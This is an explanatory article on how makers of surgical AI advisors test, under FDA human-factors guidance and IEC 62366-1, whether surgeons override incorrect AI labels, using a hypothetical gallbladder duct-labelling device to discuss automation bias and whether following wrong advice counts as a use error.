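# Testing whether surgeons override incorrect AI advice: summative human-factors tests and the measurement of automation bias

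## What is tested when a surgeon works with an AI advisor?

During an operation, a surgical AI advisor analyses the camera picture, the patient's scans or the position of the instruments and shows the surgeon the result. Some advisors colour an artery on the screen, some warn that an instrument is close to a nerve, and some propose where to cut. An *advisory* is any label, overlay, alert, measurement or proposed action that identifies something, warns of a danger or recommends what to do. The surgeon stays in charge and can *override* an advisory by rejecting it and acting differently in time to prevent the harm it would have caused.

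Every AI advisor makes mistakes, and its safety case (the maker's documented argument that the device is safe enough to sell) often depends on the surgeon catching them. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, that developers currently design surgical AI on the assumption that the surgeon will provide critical oversight. A maker can test this assumption before sale. Surgeons like those who will use the device work with the finished product in a simulated operation, where it gives them some advice that the testers know is wrong. Observers record how often the surgeons reject the wrong advice.

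The test measures how well the surgeon and the software perform together. A much less accurate system with obvious errors can therefore do better than one that is nearly always right but whose few errors surgeons cannot recognise.

### Kinds of advisory and how a surgeon overrides them

Anatomy overlays are coloured outlines or names that software draws over the live picture. They suit keyhole surgery because the surgeon already operates from a video screen. Their most troubling error is a confident label on the wrong tissue. In a review of research on such systems for gallbladder surgery, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that, by their reconstruction of the figures, found the main bile duct in 465 of 468 short video clips that showed it, but also reported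 it in 25 of the 31 that did not. To override a label, the surgeon has to examine the tissue itself, conclude that the label does not fit, and dissect or cut elsewhere. Switching the overlay off is not enough if the surgeon still acts on what it showed.

Danger alerts mark a hazardous region or sound an alarm when an instrument approaches one. If an alert is false, the surgeon overrides it by carrying on. A missed hazard is worse, because the surgeon has no alert to reject and must notice the danger without help. A test of GoNoGoNet, a research system that colours the area around the gallbladder as relatively safe or hazardous to dissect, suggests how this could happen. Researchers ran it on recordings of 11 operations that had ended in bile duct injury. Cosma and colleagues report that some of the instrument movements that caused the injuries were in areas the model classed as safe.

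Navigation systems show where an instrument is in relation to the patient's anatomy. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, July 2026) reported that one such system, TESSA, had received *de novo* classification from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency's route for new kinds of device of low to moderate risk. TESSA builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy from MRI or CT scans and lays it over the live video of keyhole joint surgery. A navigation display can look normal even when it shows an instrument a few millimetres from its true position. To override it, the surgeon stops and checks the position against something independent, such as a landmark they can see or touch.

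*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, describes alleged failures of this kind in TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. After the maker added machine learning to the device, the FDA received unconfirmed reports that at least 10 patients were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. In one lawsuit over a stroke, the patient's lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is right, the surgeon had no cue that would have prompted an override. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says that no credible evidence connects the device or its AI to any injury, and the FDA does not intend such reports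 to determine causes.

In some joint replacements, software uses a scan to plan where the bone should be cut, and the surgeon approves or amends the plan before the robot helps carry it out. A landmark misplaced on the scan can produce a plan that looks sound but is wrong. The surgeon overrides the plan by editing or rejecting it, usually with minutes to think. There is less time when the surgeon watches a robot perform a step by itself, such as milling bone. The robot's movement is then the proposed action, and the surgeon overrides it by pressing a stop button, releasing a pedal or taking back the controls. This counts as an override only if it happens before the tool reaches something it should not, since stopping the robot after the damage is done is a reaction to the error.

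### A hypothetical system for gallbladder surgery

The running example is a hypothetical device for laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the camera-guided removal of the gallbladder through small incisions. The software's only function is to outline one duct on the screen and label it as the cystic duct, the one that the surgeon may clip and cut.

The liver makes bile, a fluid that helps digest fat, and a main channel carries it to the gut. The gallbladder is a small bag that stores bile between meals. It connects to the main channel by a short side branch called the cystic duct. Below that junction, the main channel is called the common bile duct. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to close and cut the cystic duct and leave the main channel intact. The two can lie close together under fat and scar tissue, and a strong pull on the gallbladder can draw them into line, so that the main channel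 seems to run straight into the gallbladder.

The device's dangerous error is to label the common bile duct as the cystic duct. If the surgeon believes the label, clips the duct and cuts it, bile can no longer drain normally from the liver into the gut, so it leaks into the abdomen or backs up into the liver. According to Cosma and colleagues, bile duct injury can cause infection of the abdominal cavity, sepsis, scarring that narrows the ducts, repeated procedures, liver damage and a higher risk of death.

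Surgeons already make this mistake without software. In recent large series, major bile duct injury occurred in about 0.15 to 0.36% of operations. Wider definitions that include lesser injuries and leaks give 0.4 to 1.5%. An analysis of 252 such injuries, cited in the same review, traced 97% primarily to a visual illusion and only a few to poor technical skill alone. A false label would therefore push surgeons towards a visual error they are already prone to make.

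Surgeons can check the AI's label independently by obtaining the *critical view of safety*. The surgeon clears the tissue from the triangle between the ducts and the liver, frees the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirms that only two structures enter the gallbladder. A surgeon who does this properly should find that a false label does not match the exposed anatomy, and can then hold off on clipping the duct, take an X-ray of the ducts with dye, or call a colleague. Severe inflammation can make the view unsafe or impossible to obtain, so surgeons have the least evidence against a false label in the patients for whom a label would be most useful.

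The opposite error is less harmful. If the device leaves the cystic duct unlabelled, the surgeon works as before. But rejecting a correct label can still do harm, because it prolongs the operation and the surgeon may then look for the duct in a more dangerous place.

### Automation bias, complacency and justified trust

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on incorrect advice, such as clipping the common bile duct because the screen labels it "cystic duct". An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a surgeon who relies on danger alerts may keep dissecting towards an artery because no alert has sounded.

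*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that seems to be working. This drop in attention can begin long before any wrong decision. After fifty correct labels, a surgeon may glance at the fifty-first instead of inspecting the duct. This causes no visible harm while the labels stay correct, so neither the surgeon nor the hospital is likely to notice it.

Following a system that is usually right is often sensible, and it is not bias merely because the system is automated. A surgeon's trust is justified when it matches the system's reliability in the current conditions, compared with what the surgeon could do alone, and when the surgeon revises it in response to contrary evidence. Unaided surgeons can be hard to improve on. If the hypothetical device labels the wrong duct in one operation in 100, it is right 99% of the time, but surgeons without it cause a major bile duct injury in fewer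 than four operations in 1,000. A surgeon who gave up the usual checks and clipped whatever the device outlined would probably do worse than before, but might do better by keeping the checks and treating the label as a reason to look again.

A surgeon who checks the anatomy and one who relies on the AI's label clip the same duct when the label is correct. Their actions differ only when the label is wrong and the tissue shows it, so a test of reliance has to include wrong advice. Clipping the wrong duct does not by itself prove automation bias, because the surgeon may have inspected the duct carefully and fallen for the same illusion that misled surgeons before the software existed. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know what comparable surgeons do with the same view and no label.

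Hashimoto and colleagues argue that automation bias is most dangerous when the output is plausible but wrong, and that it can combine with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. If a surgeon has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct and the device labels it the same way, the surgeon loses the second opinion that the device was supposed to provide.

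### Why the surgeon's check needs evidence

Much of the safety case can depend on how often surgeons override wrong advice. If the hypothetical device is wrong in one operation in 100, as assumed above, and surgeons override 95% of its wrong labels, they will follow a wrong label in one operation in 2,000. If they override only 70%, the same software will lead them to follow a wrong label in 3 operations in 1,000, which is within the range of today's major injury rate. These figures are only a rough guide to injuries, because some surgeons who follow a wrong label will discover the mistake before they cut, and correct labels may prevent injuries that would otherwise have happened. But a maker who assumes the 95% figure without measuring it is assuming, without evidence, that surgeons will remove most of the risk.

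The same assumption appears outside engineering. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the surgeon is responsible for decisions made in an operation, and they advise surgeons to explain to patients the safeguards around an AI system, including the surgeon's role in cross-checking and overriding it. Patients may therefore consent to an operation partly because of a safeguard whose effectiveness nobody has measured.

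Clinical research has so far supplied little of the missing evidence. Of the 39 studies that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 had tested the software only offline or internally, and six were small trials in or alongside live operations. The live studies reported overrides inconsistently, and no study in the review showed a reduction in bile duct injury. The reviewers ask future studies to measure override behaviour and recovery from deliberately sampled model failures.

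An expert's approval of a display is weak evidence of how accurately the software finds small ducts. In one early study, the software scored 0.074 for detecting the cystic duct and 0.320 for the common bile duct, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two expert surgeons nevertheless judged the displayed landmarks valid in 22 of 23 test videos. Part of that gap probably arises because the score penalizes loose outlines that a surgeon would accept.

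Market authorisation does not guarantee the evidence either. According to the Reuters investigation, the FDA's rules do not require most AI-enabled devices to be tested on patients, and makers instead cite earlier devices that the agency has authorised. The agency's expectations may change. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reported in October 2026 that guidance on AI and surgical robots was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

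In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons and surgical trainees in 19 countries. They began at a course on keyhole stomach and oesophagus surgery in Utrecht in March 2026 and asked the participants to pass the questionnaire on to their teams. Its images came from robotic operations, although only 12 of the 53 respondents usually operated with a robot. Forty-two respondents (79.2%) had never used an AI tool during surgery. Forty (75.5%) agreed that they would be confident in relying on one that clinical studies had validated or a regulator had approved, and four disagreed. Respondents rated anatomy recognition the most useful function, at 4.57 on a scale of 1 to 5, followed by risk detection at 4.45, while guidance on decisions scored 3.51. These surgeons therefore most wanted labels and warnings, which are the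 kind of advice that the hypothetical gallbladder device gives.

The sample is small, and people who attend a course on new techniques may be keener on technology than most. The respondents also judged still images, and the researchers had not formally checked that their questionnaire measured what it was meant to measure. The main problem for studying overriding is that only 11 respondents had ever used such a tool in an operation, so at least 29 of the 40 who expressed confidence were predicting their reaction to something they had not tried. Their confidence is not evidence of automation bias either, because the question was about validated tools, in which confidence may well be justified. A maker has to observe what surgeons do when they are shown a wrong label, and the last opportunity before sale is the summative test, the final human-factors test of the finished device.

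## How does a summative human-factors test work, and what counts as passing?

The usual model for a summative test is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which calls it human factors validation testing. The document is guidance and not legally binding, so a maker may satisfy the regulations in another way. The test covers the user interface, which for the FDA means everything the user sees, hears or touches, including the labels, the training and the logic by which the device operates. It aims to find use errors, which are broadly things users do or fail to do that the maker did not expect and that could cause harm. Whether following a wrong label from the AI meets the full definition is a separate question.

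In August 2026, the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance with a new edition, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), but the test has hardly changed. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), by the consultancy Emergo by UL, describes new terminology and no shift in policy. According to Research Collective, another consultancy, the FDA's own list of changes has three entries: updated definitions, a revised section on documentation and the removal of a sample report outline. None of them deals with the number of participants or how manufacturers judge the results.

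### From a table of tasks to a finished design

The maker starts with a use-related risk analysis, a table of everything users do with the device and what could go wrong at each step. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), who work on the FDA's human factors team, show the recommended layout in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, a set of slides for manufacturers. A shortened version for the hypothetical gallbladder device might contain these rows:

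| User task | Possible error | Potential harm | Critical task? | Risk control | Check on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the outlined duct is the cystic duct | Surgeon accepts an outline on the common bile duct and clips it | Bile duct injury | Yes | No outline when the software is uncertain; instruction to obtain the critical view of safety | Simulated operation with a wrong outline |
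| Notice that the outline lags behind the camera picture | Surgeon places a clip by the old position | Bile duct injury | Yes | Outline disappears when it falls out of step | Simulated operation with a delayed outline |
| Switch the outline off | Surgeon cannot find the control | Short delay | No | Clearly marked button | Observation during the same operation |

To fill in such a table, analysts break each task into what the user must perceive, interpret and do. The FDA's example is a blood glucose meter, whose last three steps are reading the number, interpreting it and deciding what to do. A surgeon using the gallbladder device similarly sees the outline, judges whether it fits the tissue and decides whether to clip. Analysts can also work backwards from a bad outcome to its possible causes, and they search complaints and injury reports about similar devices. The unconfirmed reports about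 TruDi would be relevant to anyone designing another navigation display.

A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, would or could cause serious harm. Makers should sort tasks by the severity of the harm, not its likelihood, because, as the FDA explains, the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and many errors are discovered only when people use the device. A maker therefore cannot leave wrong AI labels out of the test just because the software produces them in only one operation in 100. The FDA calls rare situations in which an error could cause serious harm an important consideration for testing.

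Formative evaluation comes next, while the design can still change. Users try mock-ups and prototypes, and testers are free to ask them to think aloud, pause to discuss a problem or recruit company employees as participants. The maker of the gallbladder device might learn at this stage that surgeons take a sharp, steady outline as a sign of certainty, and could then make doubtful outlines look different. If a maker skips this work and discovers such flaws in the summative test, the FDA treats that test as formative, and the maker has to fix the design and test again.

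The FDA ranks design changes that remove the hazard as the best remedy, followed by protective measures such as interlocks and alerts. Written warnings and training come last, because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual at hand. An instruction to check every label before clipping is therefore among the weakest controls, although the safety case for an AI advisor may depend on it.

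### Who takes part

At least 15 people from each distinct group of users should take part. The FDA takes this number from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used a software program. Faulkner then calculated what share of the program's known problems smaller samples of these people would have found. Samples of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%, and doubling the sample to 30 raised the average by about two percentage points.

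Fifteen participants is therefore a practical minimum for finding design flaws, but far too few to measure precisely how often surgeons make a particular error. The FDA warns that a test may need more people when a problem is subtle or the users are highly skilled. Both apply when an experienced surgeon looks at a plausible outline on the wrong duct.

The manufacturer's employees may not serve as participants unless they are a device's only users, as with some service equipment. This rule is meant to limit bias, and the same reasoning would count against including surgeons who helped design the product and know where it fails. Participants should normally live in the United States because clinical practice may differ elsewhere.

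The FDA treats user groups as distinct when they perform different tasks with the device, or when their knowledge, experience or other characteristics would probably change how they interact with it. The agency mentions occupational specialty as one such characteristic but gives no example from surgery, so manufacturers must apply the criterion themselves.

Trainees and specialists are the clearest case for separate groups. A trainee has seen fewer inflamed or unusual gallbladders and may not know enough to doubt a label that a specialist in liver and bile duct surgery would immediately reject. If a maker pooled ten specialists with five trainees, the total would reach 15, but the test could easily miss an error that only trainees make. A general surgeon who removes gallbladders every week falls between the two, and the maker would have to justify whichever grouping it chose.

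Robotic and laparoscopic surgeons face the same anatomy and the same false label, but they use different equipment. A robotic surgeon sits at a console, often with a magnified three-dimensional view, while a laparoscopic surgeon stands at the table and looks at a monitor. They probably form distinct groups if the outline looks different on the two displays or if the control for removing it is in a different place. Among bedside staff, a nurse may start the software and confirm that it is receiving the camera picture, and an assistant may hold the camera, but neither decides which duct to clip. If one of their tasks is critical, bedside staff need their own 15 participants and scenarios.

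Four groups would require at least 60 people, most of them busy clinicians, so a maker has a financial reason to define the groups broadly. The participants in each group should also reflect the range of users it represents. For a device that communicates through a coloured outline, that range includes surgeons with poor colour vision.

### The simulated operation

Participants first receive the same training, in form and depth, that buyers of the device would receive. If hospitals will offer surgeons a half-hour online course, the maker cannot give its participants a morning with an engineer who explains how the labels go wrong. The FDA considers a test invalid if the training differs. Some time must then pass before the test so that memory of the training can fade. An hour is sometimes enough, but in other cases the gap should be a day or more.

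The device must be in its final form, and the conditions must be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. The maker reproduces dim lighting, competing alarms, distractions and multitasking where these could affect how people use the device. The session covers every critical task, in the order the tasks would occur at work. The maker also has to justify how many times each participant uses the device. One attempt suits an emergency defibrillator, which a bystander may use once in a lifetime. But a surgeon would use the gallbladder device week after week, and a single attempt soon after training would not reproduce the habits that develop with repeated use.

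Before testing begins, the maker defines successful performance for each task, so that it can't later choose the definition that makes the device look best. This takes some thought when the task is to judge a label. A surgeon shown a false outline might dissect further, order an X-ray of the ducts, call a colleague or abandon the operation. All four avoid the injury, but abandoning the operation might leave the patient needing a second procedure.

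Participants then work without help or interruption. They may consult the manual if they would have it in real life, but nobody tells them to. Thinking aloud is useful in formative rounds but unacceptable here, because people do not normally narrate their work. It could also change the result of a reliance test, because a surgeon who has to explain why a structure is the cystic duct may look at the tissue again and notice the mistake.

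Observers record use errors, repeated attempts and signs of confusion, and they time a task only when speed matters clinically. They also record *close calls*, in which a user has difficulty or makes an error but recovers before any harm occurs. Suppose a surgeon closes the jaws of the clip applier around the common bile duct, hesitates and withdraws. In a simple count, this would be a successful override, since the surgeon rejected the AI's label in time. Under the FDA's method, the maker has to investigate it as a problem, because the next surgeon may not hesitate.

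Some critical knowledge does not show in behaviour, so the testers ask about it using neutral, open-ended questions. For the gallbladder device, they might ask what the surgeon thinks the outline means, or when it might be unreliable.

After completing all the scenarios, the participant has a debriefing interview. The interviewer asks about the device in general and then about every error and difficulty the observers saw, without judging the answers. These answers can correct an observer's assumptions. For example, a surgeon who avoided the common bile duct may say that she never looked at the outline, in which case her performance was evidence of skill at anatomy but not of an ability to reject false advice. Interviews cannot replace observation because some participants do not notice their own errors and others cannot explain them.

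### What counts as passing

The FDA sets no pass rate. It describes the test as "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise" and says the purpose is not to measure how often an error occurs or to compare the result with a numerical criterion. The results should show no use errors or problems that could cause serious harm and that a better interface could eliminate or reduce.

A maker may still set its own threshold. Suppose it decides beforehand that 90% of surgeons must override a false label, and 14 of 15 (93%) do so. That exceeds the threshold, but under the FDA's approach the maker has to find out why the fifteenth surgeon clipped the wrong duct and whether a design change would have prevented it.

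To find the *root cause* of an error, testers combine what the observers saw with what the participants said. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error report the same confusion. The maker redesigns the screen and tests again, and the error disappears. A surgeon's mistake with a false label could have several root causes. The outline may have covered the edge of the duct, or the surgeon may have believed that the software could see through tissue. The simulated anatomy may also have offered no evidence against the label, in which case the surgeon might have clipped the same duct without the software.

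Another of the FDA's examples shows how hard it can be to interpret reliance. A user ignores a genuine warning that the device is overheating because earlier warnings were false. The FDA lists reducing false alarms as a possible remedy, along with a more prominent warning in the manual and more training. It thus accepts that an alert's past unreliability can cause a use error.

In the other example, a user fails to check an expiry date because he did not expect a test to include expired parts. The FDA classes this as a *test artifact*, an error caused by the test conditions, and asks for no redesign. A surgeon who clips the wrong duct might similarly say that he did not expect the label to be wrong. Dismissing that answer as an artifact would be a mistake, because a surgeon who has seen many correct labels may not expect a false one in a real operation either. The FDA warns that a report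 attributing many errors to test artifacts may point to an unrealistic test.

If serious errors persist, the maker has to change the device, its instructions or the training and provide new test data showing that the change works. A promise to make the change later is not enough, but the new test can be limited to the parts of the device that the change affects. The only alternative is to show that the remaining danger, the *residual risk*, is acceptable because the maker cannot practicably reduce the error further and the device's benefits outweigh the risk. The FDA gives the example of people who skip the disinfectant wipe before a blood glucose test. They know the risk and have read the warning but say "that's just not how I do it". A further change to the interface would probably not help, and the meter's benefit exceeds the risk of infection.

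The gallbladder device would be a harder case. A surgeon might likewise say that he doesn't work by checking every outline, but the possible harm is a severed bile duct. The FDA did not design the test to estimate how often surgeons will follow a false label, with good reason, because a percentage from 15 people can give a false impression of precision. But whoever weighs the residual risk against the benefit needs that estimate.

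Makers who sell in other countries usually follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard for what most of the world calls usability engineering. Its process is similar: the maker describes the users and the setting, identifies possible use errors, improves the interface through formative evaluation and finishes with a summative evaluation. The summative evaluation is based on *hazard-related use scenarios*, which are sequences of use that could lead to harm, and the maker may select a subset of them by severity. The standard does not require at least 15 people per group. The FDA recognises the standard and, according to Research Collective, drew on it for the definitions in the 2026 revision. In 2016 the agency cautioned that some definitions of summative usability testing leave out parts of the test it considers essential, so meeting another definition may not satisfy the FDA.

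### What the maker has to send to the FDA

A maker may carry out a test without having to submit it. On 29 May 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on what to submit, which it announced in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) and has applied since 1 August. The guidance creates three categories. In Category 1 the maker sends a conclusion and a short summary. In Category 2 the maker explains in detail why the FDA does not need new test data. In Category 3 the maker sends a full report, including the use-related risk analysis and the results of the summative test.

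Four questions, called Decision Points A to D, determine the category:

- A asks whether the maker is modifying a device that the FDA has already authorised, or reusing evidence from a similar interface of its own. If so, the maker goes to B, and otherwise straight to C.
- B asks whether the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling will change. If nothing changes, the submission is in Category 1.
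- C asks whether a new device has critical tasks, or whether a modification adds or affects any. If not, the submission is in Category 2.
- D asks whether the FDA should see test data, given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls. The answer leads to Category 2 or 3.

The gallbladder device is new and has critical tasks, so its maker would go from A to C and on to D. The outcome at D is less certain. The FDA's example of a new blood lancet also has critical tasks, but the FDA puts it in Category 2 because its interface is simple and similar products have been on sale for years. A maker might argue that a single coloured outline is just as simple. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, quotes the guidance as describing complex interfaces in terms of programming, monitoring and many steps. An outline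 involves little of that, although judging whether it is correct may be very difficult.

The better argument is that surgical AI labels lack a long record of safe use from which a maker could infer that surgeons will reject false ones. The FDA has also kept discretion over which interfaces count as complex. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of the agency's briefing for manufacturers, Maiorana declined to give a fixed definition of a complex interface, partly because artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms keep changing what "complex" means. Category 3 therefore seems the likelier result for the gallbladder device.

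Under the FDA's 2022 draft, any new or affected critical task led directly to Category 3. The FDA added Decision Point D after that draft. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, says the agency already accepted a well-supported argument in place of new test data in practice, and welcomes the change for making this formal. Lenz expects makers and reviewers to disagree about how to weigh the three considerations. In her experience, the agency's review teams expect human-factors results anyway, and she advises makers to have them ready.

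### A more accurate algorithm behind the same screen

One of the FDA's examples of a Category 1 submission involves AI advice. A company improves the detection algorithm in software it already sells for finding lesions in the digestive tract, but does not change the interface. Because the answer at Decision Point B is no, the company submits only a conclusion and a short summary. In Fiala and Maiorana's sample wording, the company states that the interface, labelling, training, users, uses and environments are unaffected and that no further risk controls are necessary. The sample does not mention whether doctors will rely on the software differently once it becomes more accurate.

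If the old version of the software often marked harmless folds of tissue, doctors had a reason to inspect every mark. With fewer false marks, they may inspect less carefully and accept a larger share of the false marks that remain. The new version may also make different mistakes, which doctors have not learned to recognise. Similarly, in the FDA's example of the ignored overheating warning, the user's behaviour changed because of the device's earlier false alarms, not because of how the warning looked.

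Invented rates for the gallbladder device show how large the effect could be. At the 95% override rate assumed earlier, surgeons follow a false label in one operation in 2,000. Suppose an update halves the software's errors, from one operation in 100 to one in 200. If greater trust lowers the override rate to 90%, surgeons follow a false label as often as before. If the override rate falls to 80%, they follow a false label in one operation in 1,000, twice as often as before the update. A real update might leave the override rate unchanged or even raise it, for example if the remaining errors were easier to see.

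The FDA's example is defensible because algorithms change often, and a new summative test for every improvement would delay updates that help patients. The category also governs only what a company submits. Fiala confirmed at the FDA briefing that it does not determine which human-factors work a company should do, and said that companies should keep their human-factors records whether or not they submit them.

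But the 2016 guidance gives a maker grounds to consider more than changes to the screen. In it, the FDA asks for a risk analysis of every aspect of users' interactions that a modification affects, "either directly or indirectly", and a change in how carefully doctors check the output is an indirect effect. If the new accuracy figures appear in the labelling, the answer at Decision Point B also becomes yes, and the company has to consider whether the update affects an existing critical task. For the gallbladder device, a maker could investigate at modest cost by repeating only the false-label scenarios with surgeons who have had time to get used to the more accurate version.

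## Is following a wrong AI advisory a use error?

A summative test looks for use errors, so whether it has to cover wrong AI advice depends on whether following that advice counts as a use error. In the gallbladder example, the software outlines the common bile duct by mistake, and the surgeon then clips it. The FDA's definition of use error excludes results caused solely by device failure, so a manufacturer can argue that a surgeon who trusts a wrong label has made no use error.

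### The definition, clause by clause

In section 3.9 of its 2016 guidance, the FDA defines a use error as something the user does or fails to do that "was different from that expected by the manufacturer". It must also have caused a result that meets three conditions:

- The result "was different from the result expected by the user".
- It "was not caused solely by device failure".
- It "did or could result in harm".

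The conditions about user expectation and harm are easy to apply. The surgeon meant to close a side branch but closed the main channel instead, which can seriously injure the patient. The definition also includes results that could cause harm, so it covers a surgeon who clips the common bile duct but notices before cutting it.

The manufacturer's own documents establish what it expected the surgeon to do. If it expects surgeons to clip whatever the software outlines, a surgeon who does so has made no use error. If the safety case depends on surgeons comparing each outline with the tissue, a surgeon who clips an outlined common bile duct has departed from what the manufacturer expected. To be consistent, a manufacturer that claims the surgeon's check as a safeguard must therefore accept that a failed check is a use error.

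The condition about device failure is harder to apply because the guidance does not define "device failure", and a wrong label may not be one. If the maker specifies that the software will be right in 99 operations out of 100, the software still meets its specification when it is wrong in the hundredth. If a wrong label does count as a failure, it can be the sole cause even though the software cannot clip anything by itself. A blood glucose meter with a false reading does not inject insulin either, yet most people would blame the meter if a patient then took the wrong dose.

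The surgeon can usually check the outline against the tissue, while the patient often has nothing to check the number against. It would be sensible to treat device failure as the sole cause only when the user had no reasonable way to detect the failure. The FDA does not state this rule, but its guidance includes a diagram in which use hazards and device failure hazards overlap.

IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard, defines use error more broadly, as any action or lack of action while using the device that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The manufacturer never intended a clip on the common bile duct, so it no longer matters whether it expected surgeons to trust the outline. The result doesn't have to be harmful either. However, a note to the definition excludes malfunctions that cause an unexpected result, and it does not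 contain the word "solely". A manufacturer that classes wrong labels as malfunctions could rely on that note. The standard's wording matters to American manufacturers too, because the FDA drew on it when updating its definitions in 2026.

Automation bias does not fit the FDA's definition of *abnormal use*, though a maker might classify unchecked trust that way. The FDA reserves the term for intentional acts or omissions that are violative or reckless and that interface design cannot reasonably control. That could describe a surgeon who deliberately ignored the instructions, but people who rely too much on a display seldom decide to do so. The FDA also counts inappropriate habits that a maker could have anticipated among the sources of use-related hazards, and makers can anticipate that surgeons will come to trust a label that is usually right.

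### Performance failure or use error?

On the *performance-failure reading*, the wrong label is the whole problem:

1. The software's purpose is to label the cystic duct correctly.
2. It labelled the common bile duct instead, so it failed.
3. The surgeon understood the label as the maker intended and acted on it.
4. The injury therefore results from a device failure and not from a use error.
5. The maker should make the software more accurate and prove the improvement with accuracy tests.

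This reading keeps responsibility for wrong labels with the company that can reduce them. Its weak point is the step from the third premise to the fourth, which leaves out the evidence the surgeon can see.

On the *use-error reading*, rejecting wrong labels is part of the surgeon's work with the device:

1. The maker knows that some labels will be wrong.
2. Its safety case counts on the surgeon to detect and reject them.
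3. A surgeon who fails to do so could cause serious harm, so this is a critical task.
4. The tissue usually contradicts a wrong label, so device failure is not the sole cause when a surgeon follows one.
5. The interface affects whether the surgeon notices the contradiction.
6. Following a wrong label is therefore a use error, and the summative test has to cover it.

The fifth premise has some support. Hashimoto and colleagues cite recent evidence that the way an AI system presents its output can change how much users trust it, and so how likely they are to verify it. The second premise would not apply if a maker did not rely on the surgeon at all, but the maker would then have to show that the software is safe enough by itself, and software that labels the wrong duct in one operation in 100 would not be safe enough.

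In human factors work, the term "use error" does not assign fault, though surgeons may object that it blames them for a machine's mistake. Testers look for the causes of a use error in the design first. Legal responsibility is a separate question, which Hashimoto and colleagues leave open. They ask whether a surgeon is negligent for following flawed advice, and whether one would be negligent for ignoring advice that was better than the surgeon's own judgement.

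The use-error reading fits the FDA's definition better whenever the safety case depends on the surgeon's check and the tissue makes that check possible, but accuracy testing is still necessary. Suppose two versions of the gallbladder software each label the wrong duct in one operation in 100. When they are wrong, one version's outline flickers between the ducts and the other's stays steady. Both could score the same on accuracy tests, although surgeons would probably reject more of the flickering outlines. A test of how surgeons respond to wrong outlines, in turn, doesn't measure how often the software produces them. A maker therefore needs both kinds of test to estimate how often surgeons will follow a wrong label.

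The shortened risk analysis for the gallbladder device already took the use-error reading when it listed judging the outlined duct as a user task. On the performance-failure reading, the maker would record a wrong outline only as a software fault. Here is the fuller row that the use-error reading requires, with its columns turned into lines:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Detect an outline on the wrong duct and reject it before closing a clip |
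| What the surgeon must perceive | Where the outlined duct begins and where it leads |
| What the surgeon must conclude | The anatomy does not fit the label |
| What the surgeon must do | Hold back the clip, then dissect further, X-ray the ducts or call a colleague |
| Possible use errors | Does not inspect the tissue; inspects it but explains away the mismatch; notices the mismatch only after cutting |
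| Potential harm | Bile duct injury |
| Critical task? | Yes |
| Possible causes in the interface | Outline hides the junction of the ducts; outline looks equally certain when the software is unsure |
| Risk controls | Thin, transparent outline; no outline when the software is uncertain; reminder to obtain the critical view of safety |
| Check on the controls | Simulated operation with a wrong outline |

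### Hard cases

Surgeons cannot detect some wrong advice. A navigation display may show an instrument a few millimetres from its true position, deep in bone, where the surgeon has no visible landmark. If the surgeon follows the display and causes an injury, device failure is plausibly the sole cause. Testing whether surgeons reject such an error would be pointless, and the manufacturer has to control it through accuracy or an independent position check.

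When the tissue around the gallbladder is severely inflamed, the surgeon cannot tell whether the AI's label is correct, but acting on it may still be a use error. If the instructions require the critical view of safety before clipping, a surgeon who clips without it has departed from what the maker expected, even if the label was correct. The proper response to a label that nobody can verify is to refuse to act on it, and a maker can test whether surgeons do so.

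Another surgeon might inspect the duct carefully and still be misled by the visual illusion. This is a use error, because the FDA's definition applies however careful the user was, but it need not be automation bias. The FDA also treats it as a use-related hazard when a device demands perceptual or cognitive abilities beyond those of its users. If competent surgeons look properly and still accept the wrong outline, the maker has given them a task they cannot reliably perform, and telling them to be more careful will not help.

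A system that should warn of danger may give no alert as the instrument approaches an artery. The surgeon then has no advice to reject, but continuing can still be a use error, because the definition of use error includes a lack of action and the maker presumably expected the surgeon to keep watching for arteries. The error is difficult to link to the device, though, because surgeons also miss arteries when they have no alert system. The missing alert contributes to these errors only if surgeons with the system miss more arteries than comparable surgeons without it.

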